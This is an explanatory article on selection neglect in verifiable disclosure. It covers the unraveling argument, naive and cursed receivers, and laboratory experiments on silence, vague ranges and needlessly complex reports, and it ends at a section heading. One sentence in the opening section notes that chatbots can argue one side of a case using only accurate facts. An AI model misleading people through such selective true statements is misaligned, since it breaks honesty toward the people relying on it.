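# Selection neglect: how people misjudge true information that has been selectively disclosed

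## Why withholding bad news should fail, and what a naive receiver is

Selection neglect is the tendency to treat a filtered sample of evidence as if it were unfiltered. For example, someone might read five glowing reviews on a manufacturer's website and think as highly of the product as if five reviews picked at random had all been glowing. Each review may be genuine and accurate, but the reader forms a mistaken belief because the manufacturer chose which reviews to show and the reader didn't allow for that.

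Economists came to this subject through an argument, developed in the early 1980s, that a speaker who cannot lie should also be unable to mislead. A sensible listener assumes the worst about whatever the speaker leaves out, so the speaker, knowing this, leaves nothing out. Experiments since then have found that many listeners only partly allow for what is left out. The question now has practical importance for chatbots too, since a chatbot can argue one side of a case using only accurate facts.

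Suppose a job applicant has a final examination mark between 1 and 5, where 5 is best. She knows her mark but the employer does not, and she decides whether to attach the certificate to her application. The applicant is the sender, who holds information and decides what to show. The employer is the receiver, who forms a belief from what the sender shows. Economists call this kind of communication verifiable disclosure. The sender may stay silent or choose what to show, but she cannot say anything false, here because the employer can check any mark against the certificate. She may be vague as long as what she says is true, so an applicant with a 4 may write that she got "at least a 3".

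### The unraveling argument

Suppose the five marks are equally likely, the employer wants to guess the mark as accurately as possible, and the applicant's salary is proportional to the guess. She therefore wants a high guess whatever her mark is, and the employer knows this.

If every applicant stays silent, silence carries no information, and the employer's best guess is the average of all five marks, which is 3. An applicant with a 5 can raise the guess from 3 to 5 by attaching her certificate, so she does. The employer can now rule out a 5 whenever an applicant is silent. The average of the remaining marks is 2.5, so an applicant with a 4 does better by showing it. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so an applicant with a 3 discloses too. The average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so an applicant with a 2 also discloses. Only an applicant with a 1 has nothing to gain, and the employer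 reads silence as a 1.

Economists call this chain of inferences unraveling. The parties work through the rounds in their heads, so no time has to pass. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, stressed that buyers can draw the conclusion without any experience of the seller; they only have to ask which kind of seller would profit from saying nothing. His example is a box that can hold from zero to 100 apples. If the seller labels it "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

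Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product and earns more commission the more the buyer orders. The salesman can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them. In one kind of equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing course alone, the buyer ignores everything the salesman says, so the salesman has no reason to say anything useful. Milgrom excluded this kind because he thought it unreasonable to suppose that a buyer would ignore even very precise information. Once he required the buyer to act on whatever the reports imply, the only equilibrium left was full disclosure. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

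His proof is shorter than the chain of steps, and it shows exactly where naivety does harm. In the example, an applicant can always secure a guess equal to her true mark by attaching the certificate, so no applicant settles for less. A rational employer's guesses are right on average, so the average guess over all applicants equals the average mark, 3. Since the averages are equal and nobody gets a guess below her mark, nobody gets one above it either, so no applicant gains by withholding her certificate.

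Grossman asked what a law compelling sellers to disclose could add to a law against lying. Some people argue for disclosure laws on the ground that sellers withhold useful facts they could disclose at little cost, in order to mislead buyers. Where his argument holds, a disclosure law adds nothing, because sellers volunteer everything anyway. He chose conditions unfavorable to his conclusion, with a single seller whose customers have never dealt with him and never will again. The result is easier to see with free entry, because any good seller whom buyers group with bad ones can disclose at no cost and get a higher price.

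### What the argument assumes

The conclusion is strong, and it rests on conditions that real applicants and employers may not meet.

- The receiver knows that the sender is informed. In Grossman's example buyers know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box.
- Disclosure is free, and the sender can prove everything she knows. Milgrom notes that his model takes this to an extreme: in effect the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can detect any withholding.
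- The receiver knows what the sender wants. If some applicants had a reason to look weak, silence could hide a 5.
- Receivers reason correctly, and senders expect them to. One employer who draws every inference is no use to the argument if applicants believe that most employers do not.

The first two conditions can fail without anybody making a mistake. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back forecasts whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's quality test is occasionally inconclusive. He announces a good result but keeps quiet after a bad one, as he would if the test had been inconclusive. In the example, suppose that half of all applicants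 are still waiting for their marks and cannot prove it. Applicants with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and be mistaken for those still waiting, and a perfectly rational employer guesses that a silent applicant's mark is about 2.6.

Costs also keep people silent. Suppose an applicant with a mark of 2 must pay the equivalent of 1.2 marks of salary for a certified copy. Disclosing leaves her with 0.8, while staying silent gets her at least 1, even if the employer assumes the worst. She therefore stays silent whatever the employer thinks. Grossman saw that warranties partly solve this problem for sellers. A used-car dealer may find it expensive to prove how carefully the previous owner drove, but he can promise to pay if the car breaks down. If he offers less than a full warranty, buyers can infer that he is trying to mislead them about the car's quality.

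In both of these cases, receivers are right on average. A firm's silence is therefore weak evidence that its customers are gullible. The firm may have nothing to report or may find reporting expensive, and buyers may be interpreting its silence correctly. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give every sender the information, make disclosure free and explain the payoffs to both sides. The main remaining explanations for any failure are then the receiver's reasoning and the sender's expectation of it.

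### Naive receivers

A naive receiver takes the evidence she sees at face value and infers nothing from what she does not see. A naive employer believes a certificate that shows a 4, and if the applicant shows nothing, she guesses 3, as anyone would before opening the application. The benchmark is a Bayesian receiver, who updates by the rules of probability and knows how the sender chooses what to show.

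Suppose half of the employers are naive, and an applicant cannot tell which kind will read her application. What matters to her is then the average guess. Let the applicants with a 1 and a 2 both stay silent. Naive employers guess 3. Bayesian employers know that a silent applicant has a 1 or a 2, and guess 1.5. The average is

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

By staying silent, the applicant with a 2 gains a quarter of a mark and the applicant with a 1 gains 1.25 marks. The applicant with a 3 still discloses, since 3 is more than 2.25. Unraveling starts from the top as before but stops one step earlier.

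Disclosure goes further when fewer employers are naive. If less than a third are naive, the applicant with a 2 always does better by disclosing, and only the applicant with a 1 hides. She still gains from hiding. When a fifth of employers are naive, for example, the average guess on silence is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 1 under the full argument. When between a third and a half of employers are naive, either pattern can hold, depending on what Bayesian employers expect. The applicant with a 2 discloses if they expect only a 1 to hide, because the average guess on silence is then below 2. If they expect a 2 to hide as well, the average guess is above 2 and she hides.

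| Share of naive employers | Marks that applicants withhold | Average guess on silence | Average guess over all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| One fifth | 1 | 1.40 | 3.08 |
| Half | 1 and 2 | 2.25 | 3.30 |
| All | 1 and 2 | 3.00 | 3.60 |

The last column shows which part of Milgrom's proof no longer holds. Every applicant can still get at least her true mark. But the average guess is now higher than the average true mark, because applicants who withhold low marks are guessed to have higher ones.

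Naive employers make the larger errors, because they guess 3 for applicants whose hidden marks average 1.5 (or are exactly 1, if only the weakest hide). But their naivety also makes Bayesian employers less accurate. When half the market is naive, applicants with a 2 stop disclosing their marks. A Bayesian employer who could previously tell a 2 from a 1 then has to guess 1.5 for both, and is wrong by half a mark each time even though her reasoning is correct.

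Few people are likely to be wholly naive or wholly Bayesian, and economists have a standard way to describe those in between. In the model from *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005), each player correctly predicts how often other people take each action, but underestimates how far those actions depend on what the other people know. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the winner tends to be the one with the most inflated estimate, so winning is a sign that the field is smaller than the winner thought. A bidder may know how often rivals bid low, but still pay too much because she misses that a low bid reflects a low estimate.

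Silence has the same structure as a rival's low bid. A fully cursed employer may know that two applicants in five leave out their certificates. She does not connect leaving it out with having a poor mark, and so her guess stays at 3. (A certificate that she does see she believes, since it proves its own contents.) Partial cursedness can then be expressed as a single number *c* between 0 and 1, the weight she puts on the mistaken view. When marks 1 and 2 are silent, her guess is

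*c* × 3 + (1 − *c*) × 1.5.

The receiver is Bayesian at *c* = 0 and naive at *c* = 1. At values in between, she shows what experimenters call insufficient skepticism. She lowers her estimate when the sender is silent, but by too little.

At *c* = 0.5 this employer guesses 2.25, which is also the average guess in a market where half the employers are naive and half are Bayesian. The same match holds at other values of *c*, so every figure in the table stays the same if the first column is read as the degree of naivety of a single typical employer. The distinction doesn't matter to applicants whose salary depends only on the average guess, but it does matter to anyone who wants to correct the error, because a few completely credulous people need different help from many slightly credulous ones. Since the averages are the same in both cases, one has to check whether individual answers cluster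 at 3 and 1.5 or spread out between them.

Eyster and Rabin fitted a one-parameter version of the cursed model, which includes full rationality as a special case, to data from a broad range of experiments. Parameter values that correspond to cursedness fitted better than the rational value. This is decent evidence for the general mistake, but a free parameter will rarely fit worse than one fixed at the rational value, so the size of the improvement matters more than its existence. Miettinen (2009), in *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, proved that partially cursed behaviour corresponds to a form of reasoning by analogy, in which a player groups different situations together and expects the group's average behaviour in each of them. On this reading, the naive employer has a single estimate of how often applicants attach certificates, when she needs one for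 strong applicants and another for weak ones.

Eyster and Rabin's original analysis treats each player as choosing a complete plan in advance. In disclosure, however, the sender moves first and the receiver responds. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the idea to games with several stages. The direct evidence on disclosure comes from the laboratory, where *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders stayed silent.

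### Concealment and selection

In concealment, the sender shows less than she could, and the receiver can see that something is missing. For example, an employer can see that there is no certificate in the envelope. All of the reasoning so far depends on the receiver seeing this gap and drawing inferences from it.

Suppose instead that the employer asks for three letters of reference, and the applicant has worked for ten supervisors. She gets a letter from all ten and sends the best three. This is selection, where the sender fills the available space with the most favourable true items from a larger pool, so that nothing looks missing.

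Three favourable letters are much weaker evidence when the applicant has chosen them than when they are picked at random. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and half are weak, that a supervisor writes a favourable letter about a strong applicant with probability 0.8 and about a weak one with probability 0.4, and that supervisors judge independently. If three letters picked at random are all favourable, the odds that the applicant is strong are 0.8³ to 0.4³, or eight to one, which is a probability of 89 per cent. But a strong applicant with ten letters to choose from will almost always find three favourable ones, and a weak applicant will find three about 83 per cent of the time. Three favourable letters chosen by the applicant therefore raise the probability that she is strong from 50 per cent to only about 55. An employer who concludes 89 per cent has fallen into selection neglect,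 because she has applied arithmetic that is correct for a random sample to letters the applicant selected.

Milgrom had already described this case in 1981. He assumed that the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and showed that in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the most favourable items that fit. The buyer stays as suspicious as before and assumes that no unreported item is better than the worst reported one. Most later research still focused on concealment. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in an experiment by varying how much evidence the sender holds and how much she can show.

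Concealment and selection should be kept apart for two reasons. The first is psychological. An employer may notice a missing certificate and wonder why it is missing, but when she sees three good letters, nothing reminds her of the other seven supervisors. Errors may therefore be larger under selection, though this is a guess that needs evidence. The second reason is logical. Under concealment, if the four assumptions hold, a Bayesian employer can work out every applicant's mark exactly, so any remaining error is somebody's mistake. Under selection, careful reasoning brings her to the correct figure of 55 per cent and keeps her from being too optimistic on average, but she still cannot tell the strong applicant from the weak one, because she never sees the letters that would distinguish them.

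## What people infer from silence: the Jin, Luca and Martin experiment

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the simplest kind of concealment, in which a sender holds one fact and either shows it or stays silent. They recruited 324 people, about 70 per cent of them undergraduates, and ran the experiment in a computer laboratory at Harvard Business School. The rules met every condition of the unraveling argument that an experimenter can control. Senders always had the information and receivers knew it, disclosure was free, and each side could check a table to see what the other would earn. They first circulated the paper in March 2015 and published the final version in 2021.

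### How the game worked

In each round the computer matched senders and receivers at random. It drew a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it only to the sender, who clicked "report" or "skip". If she reported, the receiver saw a message stating the true number. If she skipped, the message area stayed blank, and the receiver knew from the instructions that a blank always meant the sender had chosen not to report. The receiver then guessed the number, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5.

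Both players earned experimental currency according to the guess:

receiver's earnings = 110 − 20 × |secret number − guess|¹·⁴

sender's earnings = 110 − 20 × (5 − guess)¹·⁴

The receiver earned 110 units for an exact guess, 90 if the guess was off by one and 57 if it was off by two. The sender's earnings depended only on the receiver's guess, not on the secret number. She earned 110 units for a guess of 5, 57 for a guess of 3 and 17 for a guess of 2, and she lost 29 for a guess of 1. In most sessions, 200 units were worth a dollar. Participants took home $26.60 on average, including $5 for showing up.

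Sessions had about 14 people and ran for 45 rounds. Partners were anonymous and changed from round to round, so a sender could not build a reputation for openness. There were three versions of the game:

- In the first, 114 people kept the same role throughout and received no feedback. A receiver who faced a blank screen never found out what number lay behind it.
- In the second, 120 people also received no feedback, but the computer assigned roles afresh in each round. By round 5, a participant had a 94 per cent chance of having played both roles.
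- In the third, 90 people switched roles in the same way, and after each round they saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

### What senders hid and what receivers guessed

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Switching roles, no feedback | Switching roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
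| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Difference | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Unraveling began at the top, as the theory predicts, but was incomplete. Nearly all senders with a 4 or a 5 reported it, and so did about four in five of those with a 3. The theory predicts that every sender with a 2 will report it too, but without feedback more than half stayed silent.

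Receivers in the fixed-role version faced silence 884 times. The hidden number was 1 on 436 of those occasions, 2 on 307, 3 on 97, and 4 or 5 on only 44. A receiver who had known these counts would have earned the most by guessing 1.5. A naive receiver would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. Receivers actually guessed 2.24 on average, so they treated silence as bad news, but not as bad as it was.

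The response gap measures this error as a receiver's guess minus the best guess given how senders actually behave. Measured against the average number that senders withheld, the gap was about half a unit in both versions without feedback. The average guess lay about 40 per cent of the way from the correct answer to the naive one, which corresponds to a *c* of about 0.4 in Eyster and Rabin's model of partial naivety. The same average could arise if most receivers were 40 per cent naive or if a minority were completely naive.

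This optimism lowered receivers' earnings, though small errors made little difference. Across the 884 silences in the fixed-role version, always guessing 1.5 or always guessing 2 would have earned about 95 units per guess. Always guessing 2.5 would have earned 87, and always making the naive guess of 3 would have earned 75. By Jin and colleagues' measure, receivers who faced silence without feedback fell short of the highest expected payoff by 10.5 per cent with fixed roles and 13.2 per cent with switching roles. Senders fell short of theirs by about 5 per cent.

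Senders with a 1 gained most from silence. A guess of 2.24 would pay the sender about 27 units, compared with a loss of 29 if the receiver correctly guessed 1. Senders with a 2 gained much less. A guess of 2.24 pays about 10 units more than a guess of 2, so Jin and colleagues conclude that hiding a 2 maximised a sender's expected earnings. But receivers who saw a reported 2 guessed 2.20 on average in the fixed-role version, only 0.04 less than after silence, so nearly all the profit from silence came from hiding 1s.

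With only a few cents at stake in each round, receivers may not have thought very hard. To check this, Jin and colleagues gave participants in the fixed-role version one more decision at ten times the usual pay. The 57 receivers guessed a number that a sender had withheld in an earlier round, with a computer standing in for the sender. They still fell 9.3 per cent short of the best payoff, which was statistically indistinguishable from their earlier shortfall. Senders, who made a similar decision against a computer receiver, cut their shortfall from 5.5 to 3.4 per cent, so the higher stakes seem to have made them more careful.

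Receivers in other groups also guessed too high after silence. When 84 people played with numbers from 1 to 10, the average guess after silence was 3.42, while the true average was 2.62. Among 212 people at New York University who played the switching-role version without feedback, Jin and colleagues found an average guess of 2.08 against a true average of 1.63. The guesses and the hidden numbers were lower there than at Harvard, but the gap between them, 0.45, was almost the same.

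### Wrong beliefs about senders

A receiver may guess too high because she thinks senders hide more good numbers than they actually do, in which case her guess may be sensible given what she believes. Or she may know what senders hide but fail to use that knowledge when she sees a blank screen. Guesses alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, so after the 45 rounds Jin and colleagues asked everyone who had played as a receiver to estimate what percentage of senders had reported each number.

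Bayes' rule turns these estimates into a guess that the receiver ought to have made. Suppose she thinks that senders hide every 1 and every 2, hide half of the 3s, and report everything higher. Since the numbers are equally likely, her beliefs imply an average behind silence of

(1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3) / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.8.

If she guesses about 1.8, she is acting on her beliefs and any remaining error is in those beliefs, but if she guesses 2.5, she is failing to act on them.

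Receivers' guesses followed their beliefs fairly closely. Among receivers with similar backgrounds at the same stage of the game, those whose beliefs implied an average one unit higher guessed about 0.7 units higher. But these beliefs were wrong. Receivers knew that almost nobody reported a 1, but in the two versions without feedback they thought 27 or 28 per cent of senders with a 2 reported it, when the true figures were 42 and 43 per cent. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3.

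The error about 2s had little effect by itself. If a receiver in the fixed-role version had been right about every other number, believing that 27 per cent of 2s were disclosed would have raised her estimate by only about 0.02. Wrong beliefs about 3s and above matter much more, because each hidden 3, 4 or 5 raises the average further. A receiver who overestimates how many of these higher numbers were hidden will guess too high even if she is right about the 1s.

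This is also a somewhat different mistake from the one in the cursed model. A cursed receiver is right about how often senders stay silent overall, but these receivers overestimated it, because they were roughly right about how often senders disclosed 1s and underestimated how often they disclosed higher numbers. The value of *c* conveniently summarizes how far their guesses were from correct, but it doesn't describe their beliefs very well.

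Senders understood receivers better than receivers understood them. Jin and colleagues asked senders to estimate receivers' average guess after silence. In the two versions without feedback, their estimates averaged 2.27 and 2.14, while the true figures were 2.24 and 2.28. Senders acted on these estimates in about 87 per cent of their decisions, reporting a number if it was above the guess they expected and staying silent if it was below.

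In the switching-role versions, participants played both sender and receiver. Many who hid low numbers as senders failed to draw the obvious conclusion when someone else's number was missing. Switching roles did not noticeably help, as receivers who switched guessed 2.28 after silence and those who never switched 2.24. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is harder, because a sender knows her number and only has to predict one guess, while a receiver has to imagine what senders with each of five numbers would have done.

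The stated beliefs warrant some caution. Participants earned nothing for accurate answers, and they gave them at the end, when some may have been justifying guesses they had already made. Such rationalising would strengthen the link between beliefs and guesses even if the beliefs had not caused the guesses.

### What repeated feedback changed

Receivers who saw the hidden number after each round became steadily more skeptical. The table compares them with receivers who kept one role and got no feedback.

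| Rounds | No feedback, fixed roles: average guess | True average | Feedback, switching roles: average guess | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.19 | 1.90 |
| 16–30 | 2.21 | 1.78 | 1.90 | 1.62 |
| 31–45 | 2.18 | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Without feedback, the response gap was still above half a unit in the last 15 rounds. With feedback, it stayed at about 0.3 for the first 30 rounds and then almost disappeared. Receivers lowered their guesses throughout those 30 rounds, but the gap didn't close because the numbers senders withheld were falling too.

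People learned quickly relative to the number of silences they saw, even though it took them thirty rounds. In most rounds the sender reported, so receivers learned nothing about silence. The average participant in the feedback version faced a blank screen as a receiver only seven or eight times in the whole session, and was the silent sender about as often.

Receivers learned mainly from guessing too high. After doing so, those with feedback lowered their next guess after silence by about 0.6 units relative to people who had guessed exactly right. With fixed roles and no feedback, the drop was 0.2 units. Some drop would be expected even without any learning, because an unusually high guess tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But when Jin and colleagues looked only at people whose previous guess was between 2 and 3, the extra effect of feedback was just as large. Receivers who had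 guessed too low showed no comparable correction.

Senders also disclosed more over time. The share of 2s they reported grew about 0.7 percentage points per round faster with feedback than with fixed roles and no feedback. In the last five rounds, senders with feedback reported all of their 3s and two-thirds of their 2s. Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the unraveling prediction. That description is about right for receivers' accuracy, since they guessed 1.43 after silence in those rounds and the true average was 1.33. But under full unraveling, senders would report every 2 and receivers would guess 1 after silence, which had not happened after 45 rounds.

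Even receivers who got feedback misjudged senders at the end. They thought 32 per cent of senders with a 2 had reported it, but 50 per cent had. They seem to have learned to guess low after a blank screen without learning much about why screens were blank. If so, their skepticism might not carry over to a new setting where silence takes a different form, though the experiment did not test this.

Statistics about senders did not improve people's guesses the way feedback on individual mistakes did. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed everyone in the switching-role versions how many times senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, which is enough to work out the correct guess exactly. Everyone then played five more rounds. The average guess after silence went from 2.13 to 2.17 among people who had never had feedback, and from 1.43 to 1.61 among those who had.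 Both changes were away from the correct guess, though neither was statistically significant.

A buyer finds out at once whether a cereal is crunchy, and after enough purchases she may learn what it means when a box doesn't mention crunchiness. She gets no such feedback about the fat in a salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen, and she buys houses and cars too rarely to learn much from them. Jin and colleagues think that governments that want full disclosure for products like these may have to require it. In the abstract of their 2021 article, they report that many receivers are too trusting but limit the finding to cases without repeated feedback, a limit that was absent from their 2018 abstract.

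### Confusion, caution and kindness

Some participants were confused or careless. In the fixed-role version, receivers who had read that the number was 5 guessed 4.71 on average. Errors like this matter more when the sender stays silent, because most hidden numbers are near the bottom of the scale and a random guess will usually be too high.

By a rough calculation, confusion explains only part of why receivers guessed too high after silence. Suppose that confused receivers pick a number at random, so that their guesses average 3. The average guess of 4.71 after a reported 5 then implies that about one guess in seven was random. If the same share of guesses after silence had been random and the rest had averaged the correct 1.73, the overall average would have been about 1.9, well below the actual 2.24. In the New York sessions, receivers guessed an average of 4.96 after a reported 5, which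 suggests little confusion, yet their response gap was about as large as at Harvard.

Risk aversion is a weaker explanation. Most hidden numbers were low but a few were high, so a receiver who dislikes risk might guess a little higher to avoid a very large error. Jin and colleagues calculated that a risk-neutral receiver in the fixed-role version should guess 1.62 if she could choose any number, and a moderately risk-averse one should guess 1.67, a difference of about a tenth of the gap they found. They also measured the risk attitudes of 38 people in New York with a standard series of lottery choices, and found no significant link to guesses after silence. But with only one guess per person, that test could easily have missed a modest effect.

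Jin and colleagues found no sign that receivers guessed high out of kindness, although that explanation is more plausible at first sight. A guess of 1 makes the sender lose 29 units, so a receiver might guess higher out of guilt. To test this, the researchers had 26 people in New York guess a withheld number again when no sender's earnings depended on the answer. Guesses should have fallen if kindness had been pushing them up, but they rose by 0.2 units. Jin and colleagues see a hint that receivers had been punishing silent senders, but the change was not statistically significant and the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

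The high-stakes decision at Harvard is better evidence, because a computer had replaced the sender there too, and receivers' losses were about the same. Kindness also can't easily explain why receivers were wrong about how often senders reported a 2 or a 3. Jin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the guesses and found that confusion and social motives together could not account for the over-guessing unless some receivers were naive.

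### Earlier markets that came closer to unraveling

Buyers in an earlier experiment behaved much more as the theory predicts. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey's *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions* (1989) describes laboratory markets in which sellers knew an item's quality and buyers did not. Sellers could reveal the quality or make buyers bid blind. A model in which buyers assume the worst about items of unrevealed quality predicted behaviour well, though unraveling happened gradually during trading.

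One difference is the auction, which is absent from Jin and colleagues' game, where a single receiver guesses a number. In many auctions a buyer has good reason to bid less than she thinks an item is worth, so a blind item can fetch a low price even if buyers are not especially suspicious of it. Sellers who see these low prices will then start to disclose. Jin and colleagues similarly warn that auctions, especially first-price auctions, leave room for other biases to affect disclosure. But competition among buyers could also push prices up, because the most optimistic bidder tends to win.

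Experience may matter more. The gradual unraveling in the 1989 markets resembles what happened in the feedback version at Harvard, and a buyer who overpays for a blind item and then finds out what she bought has a strong reason to bid less next time. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to be conclusive, but the Harvard sessions show directly that feedback can close most of the gap.

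King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, also studied sellers of assets, but allowed for the possibility that a seller knew nothing about the asset's quality. Buyers should then not assume the worst when a seller is silent, for the reason Dye gave about managers' forecasts. In a separate experiment on sellers' information about dividends, King and Wallin found support for unraveling. The market with possibly uninformed sellers tests a different prediction, so hidden information there would not by itself show that buyers were naive.

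## Vague, partial and welcome silence: later laboratory tests

In the Harvard game, the receiver saw either a number or a blank screen. Senders outside the laboratory have more options. A college that ranks tenth can call itself a "top ten" college, a bank can spread its fees over forty pages, and a job applicant can report one good mark and leave out a worse one. To avoid being misled, a receiver has to notice that something is missing, ask why the sender left it out, and accept the answer. Later experiments each changed one feature of the silence game, and receivers failed at different steps.

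### Vague statements

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) let some senders be vague. Their 158 participants in Munich played 15 rounds in fixed roles, with partners drawn at random each round. The secret number was between 0 and 5, and the incentives were like those at Harvard. After each round, both partners saw the number and the guess. For 78 participants, the sender could only show the exact number or stay silent. For the other 80, the sender could also give any range that contained the number, so a sender with a 2 could report "2 to 5".

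A Bayesian receiver reads "2 to 5" as a 2, because a sender with a 3 would have reported "3 to 5". A naive receiver guesses 3.5, the middle of the range, which is better for the sender than the 2.5 this receiver would guess if the sender stayed silent. The table shows the theory's predictions if half of all receivers are naive.

| Secret number | With ranges: report | Naive guess | Bayesian guess | Exact numbers only: report | Naive guess | Bayesian guess |
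|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silence | 2.5 | 0 | Silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 1 | Silence | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A ban on ranges cuts naive receivers' average error from 1.25 to 0.67. It raises Bayesian receivers' average error from 0 to 0.17, because they can no longer tell a 0 from a 1. Across both groups, average error falls from 0.63 to 0.42. Deversi and colleagues proved that the ban improves average accuracy whatever the share of naive receivers. If most receivers are Bayesian, nearly every sender discloses anyway, so the ban barely reduces their accuracy.

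Senders behaved much as the theory predicts. For every number from 2 up, the most common message was a range from the true number to 5, though senders with a 1 stayed silent more often than they gave a range. Senders disclosed something in 75 per cent of rounds when they could be vague and in 51.5 per cent when they could not.

Receivers' guesses clustered at the bottom of the range and exactly in the middle. This pattern fits a mixture of naive and Bayesian reasoning better than it fits slight credulity in everyone, but it doesn't show that each person consistently reasoned one way. Deversi and colleagues counted 43 per cent of receivers as naive, but their test was loose. A receiver qualified by choosing the exact middle in only 15 per cent of the rounds in which the sender had been vague or silent.

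On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the range, while the true numbers lay only 13 per cent of the way up. When senders could not be vague, receivers guessed about 1.65 after silence, while the true average was about 1.25. This response gap of 0.4 was a little smaller than the gap at Harvard without feedback. Receivers in both versions became more skeptical with practice but still guessed too high in the last five rounds.

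The evidence for banning ranges is mixed. Naive receivers' errors were about a quarter of a unit smaller without ranges, as predicted. Across all receivers, the improvement was only 0.06 units, which was not statistically significant. It rose to 0.16 and became significant when Deversi and colleagues kept only the 70 per cent of rounds in which senders had followed the predicted strategy. They argue that professional marketers would make fewer mistakes than students, which is plausible, but they chose this restriction after seeing the results.

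Receivers who guessed the middle of the range could see that the message was vague, because the screen showed both ends, but they failed to ask why the sender had started the range where she did. After the last round, Deversi and colleagues paid receivers to estimate what silent senders in an earlier pilot had been hiding. Receivers they had classed as naive put the average at 1.28, compared with 0.86 for the rest. Even 1.28 is far below the naive guess of 2.5, so a direct question may prompt reasoning that a vague message does not, although these receivers had also had 15 rounds of feedback by then.

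### Needlessly complex statements

A sender can also disclose everything in a form that is hard to read. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018; final version 2022), Jin, Luca and Martin changed their earlier game so that the sender could no longer stay silent. She had to report the secret number, now between 1 and 10, but she chose how many numbers to split it into. If she chose one, the receiver saw the secret number itself. If she chose 20, the computer produced 20 whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to it, and the receiver had 60 seconds to add them and guess. The 294 participants switched roles, played 30 rounds and saw the true number after each one.

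Senders used complexity to hide bad news. Those with a 1 or a 2 chose 15 or more figures over 72 per cent of the time, while those with a 9 or a 10 chose five or fewer about as often. This helped the senders with low numbers. The median guess was correct for every number, but the average guess was 1.2 too high when the number was 1 and 0.9 too high when it was 2.

Some of this is bad arithmetic, because when the answer is 1, any wrong total is too high. But receivers also guessed too high when senders used long reports to hide middling numbers. Jin and colleagues could not reproduce that pattern with a statistical model in which receivers made arithmetic errors but otherwise reasoned correctly.

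Most receivers also understood that long reports tended to hide low numbers. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked participants for the average number behind reports of 16 to 20 figures. Their answers averaged 2.5, while the true average was 3.6, and only 12.6 per cent of participants overestimated it. Yet receivers facing such reports had guessed 4.2 on average. They were too pessimistic when asked about long reports in general, but too optimistic when guessing the number behind a particular one.

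Jin and colleagues think that overconfidence explains much of the difference. Suppose, to simplify, that a long report hides a 2 nine times out of ten and a 7 otherwise, and that a receiver who adds wrongly always mistakes one for the other. She adds up the figures and gets 7. If she adds correctly 80 per cent of the time, the probability that the number really is 7 is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31,

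and her best guess is about 3.5. If she believes that she adds correctly 98 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.84 and she guesses about 6.2. She knows perfectly well that long reports usually hide low numbers, but she trusts her own sum too much to act on it.

About a third of the 160 people who took an addition test afterwards thought they had done better than they had. When Jin and colleagues added naivety to their model at the rate they had measured, it predicted guesses better, but it reproduced the over-guessing of middling numbers only when they also added overconfidence. In an earlier abstract, they blamed overconfidence alone, but the abstract of the published *Complex Disclosure* lists naivety and overconfidence as possible causes. The more cautious wording is better supported, because participants earned nothing for accurate answers about long reports and gave those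 answers only at the end.

Receivers in the complexity game noticed the complexity and mostly knew the reason for it, but they gave that knowledge too little weight. Feedback also helped them less than it had helped people facing a blank screen. Jin and colleagues found similar rates of over-guessing in the final ten rounds. One possible reason is that a receiver who learns that she guessed too high can blame a mistake in her addition.

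### One attribute shown and one hidden

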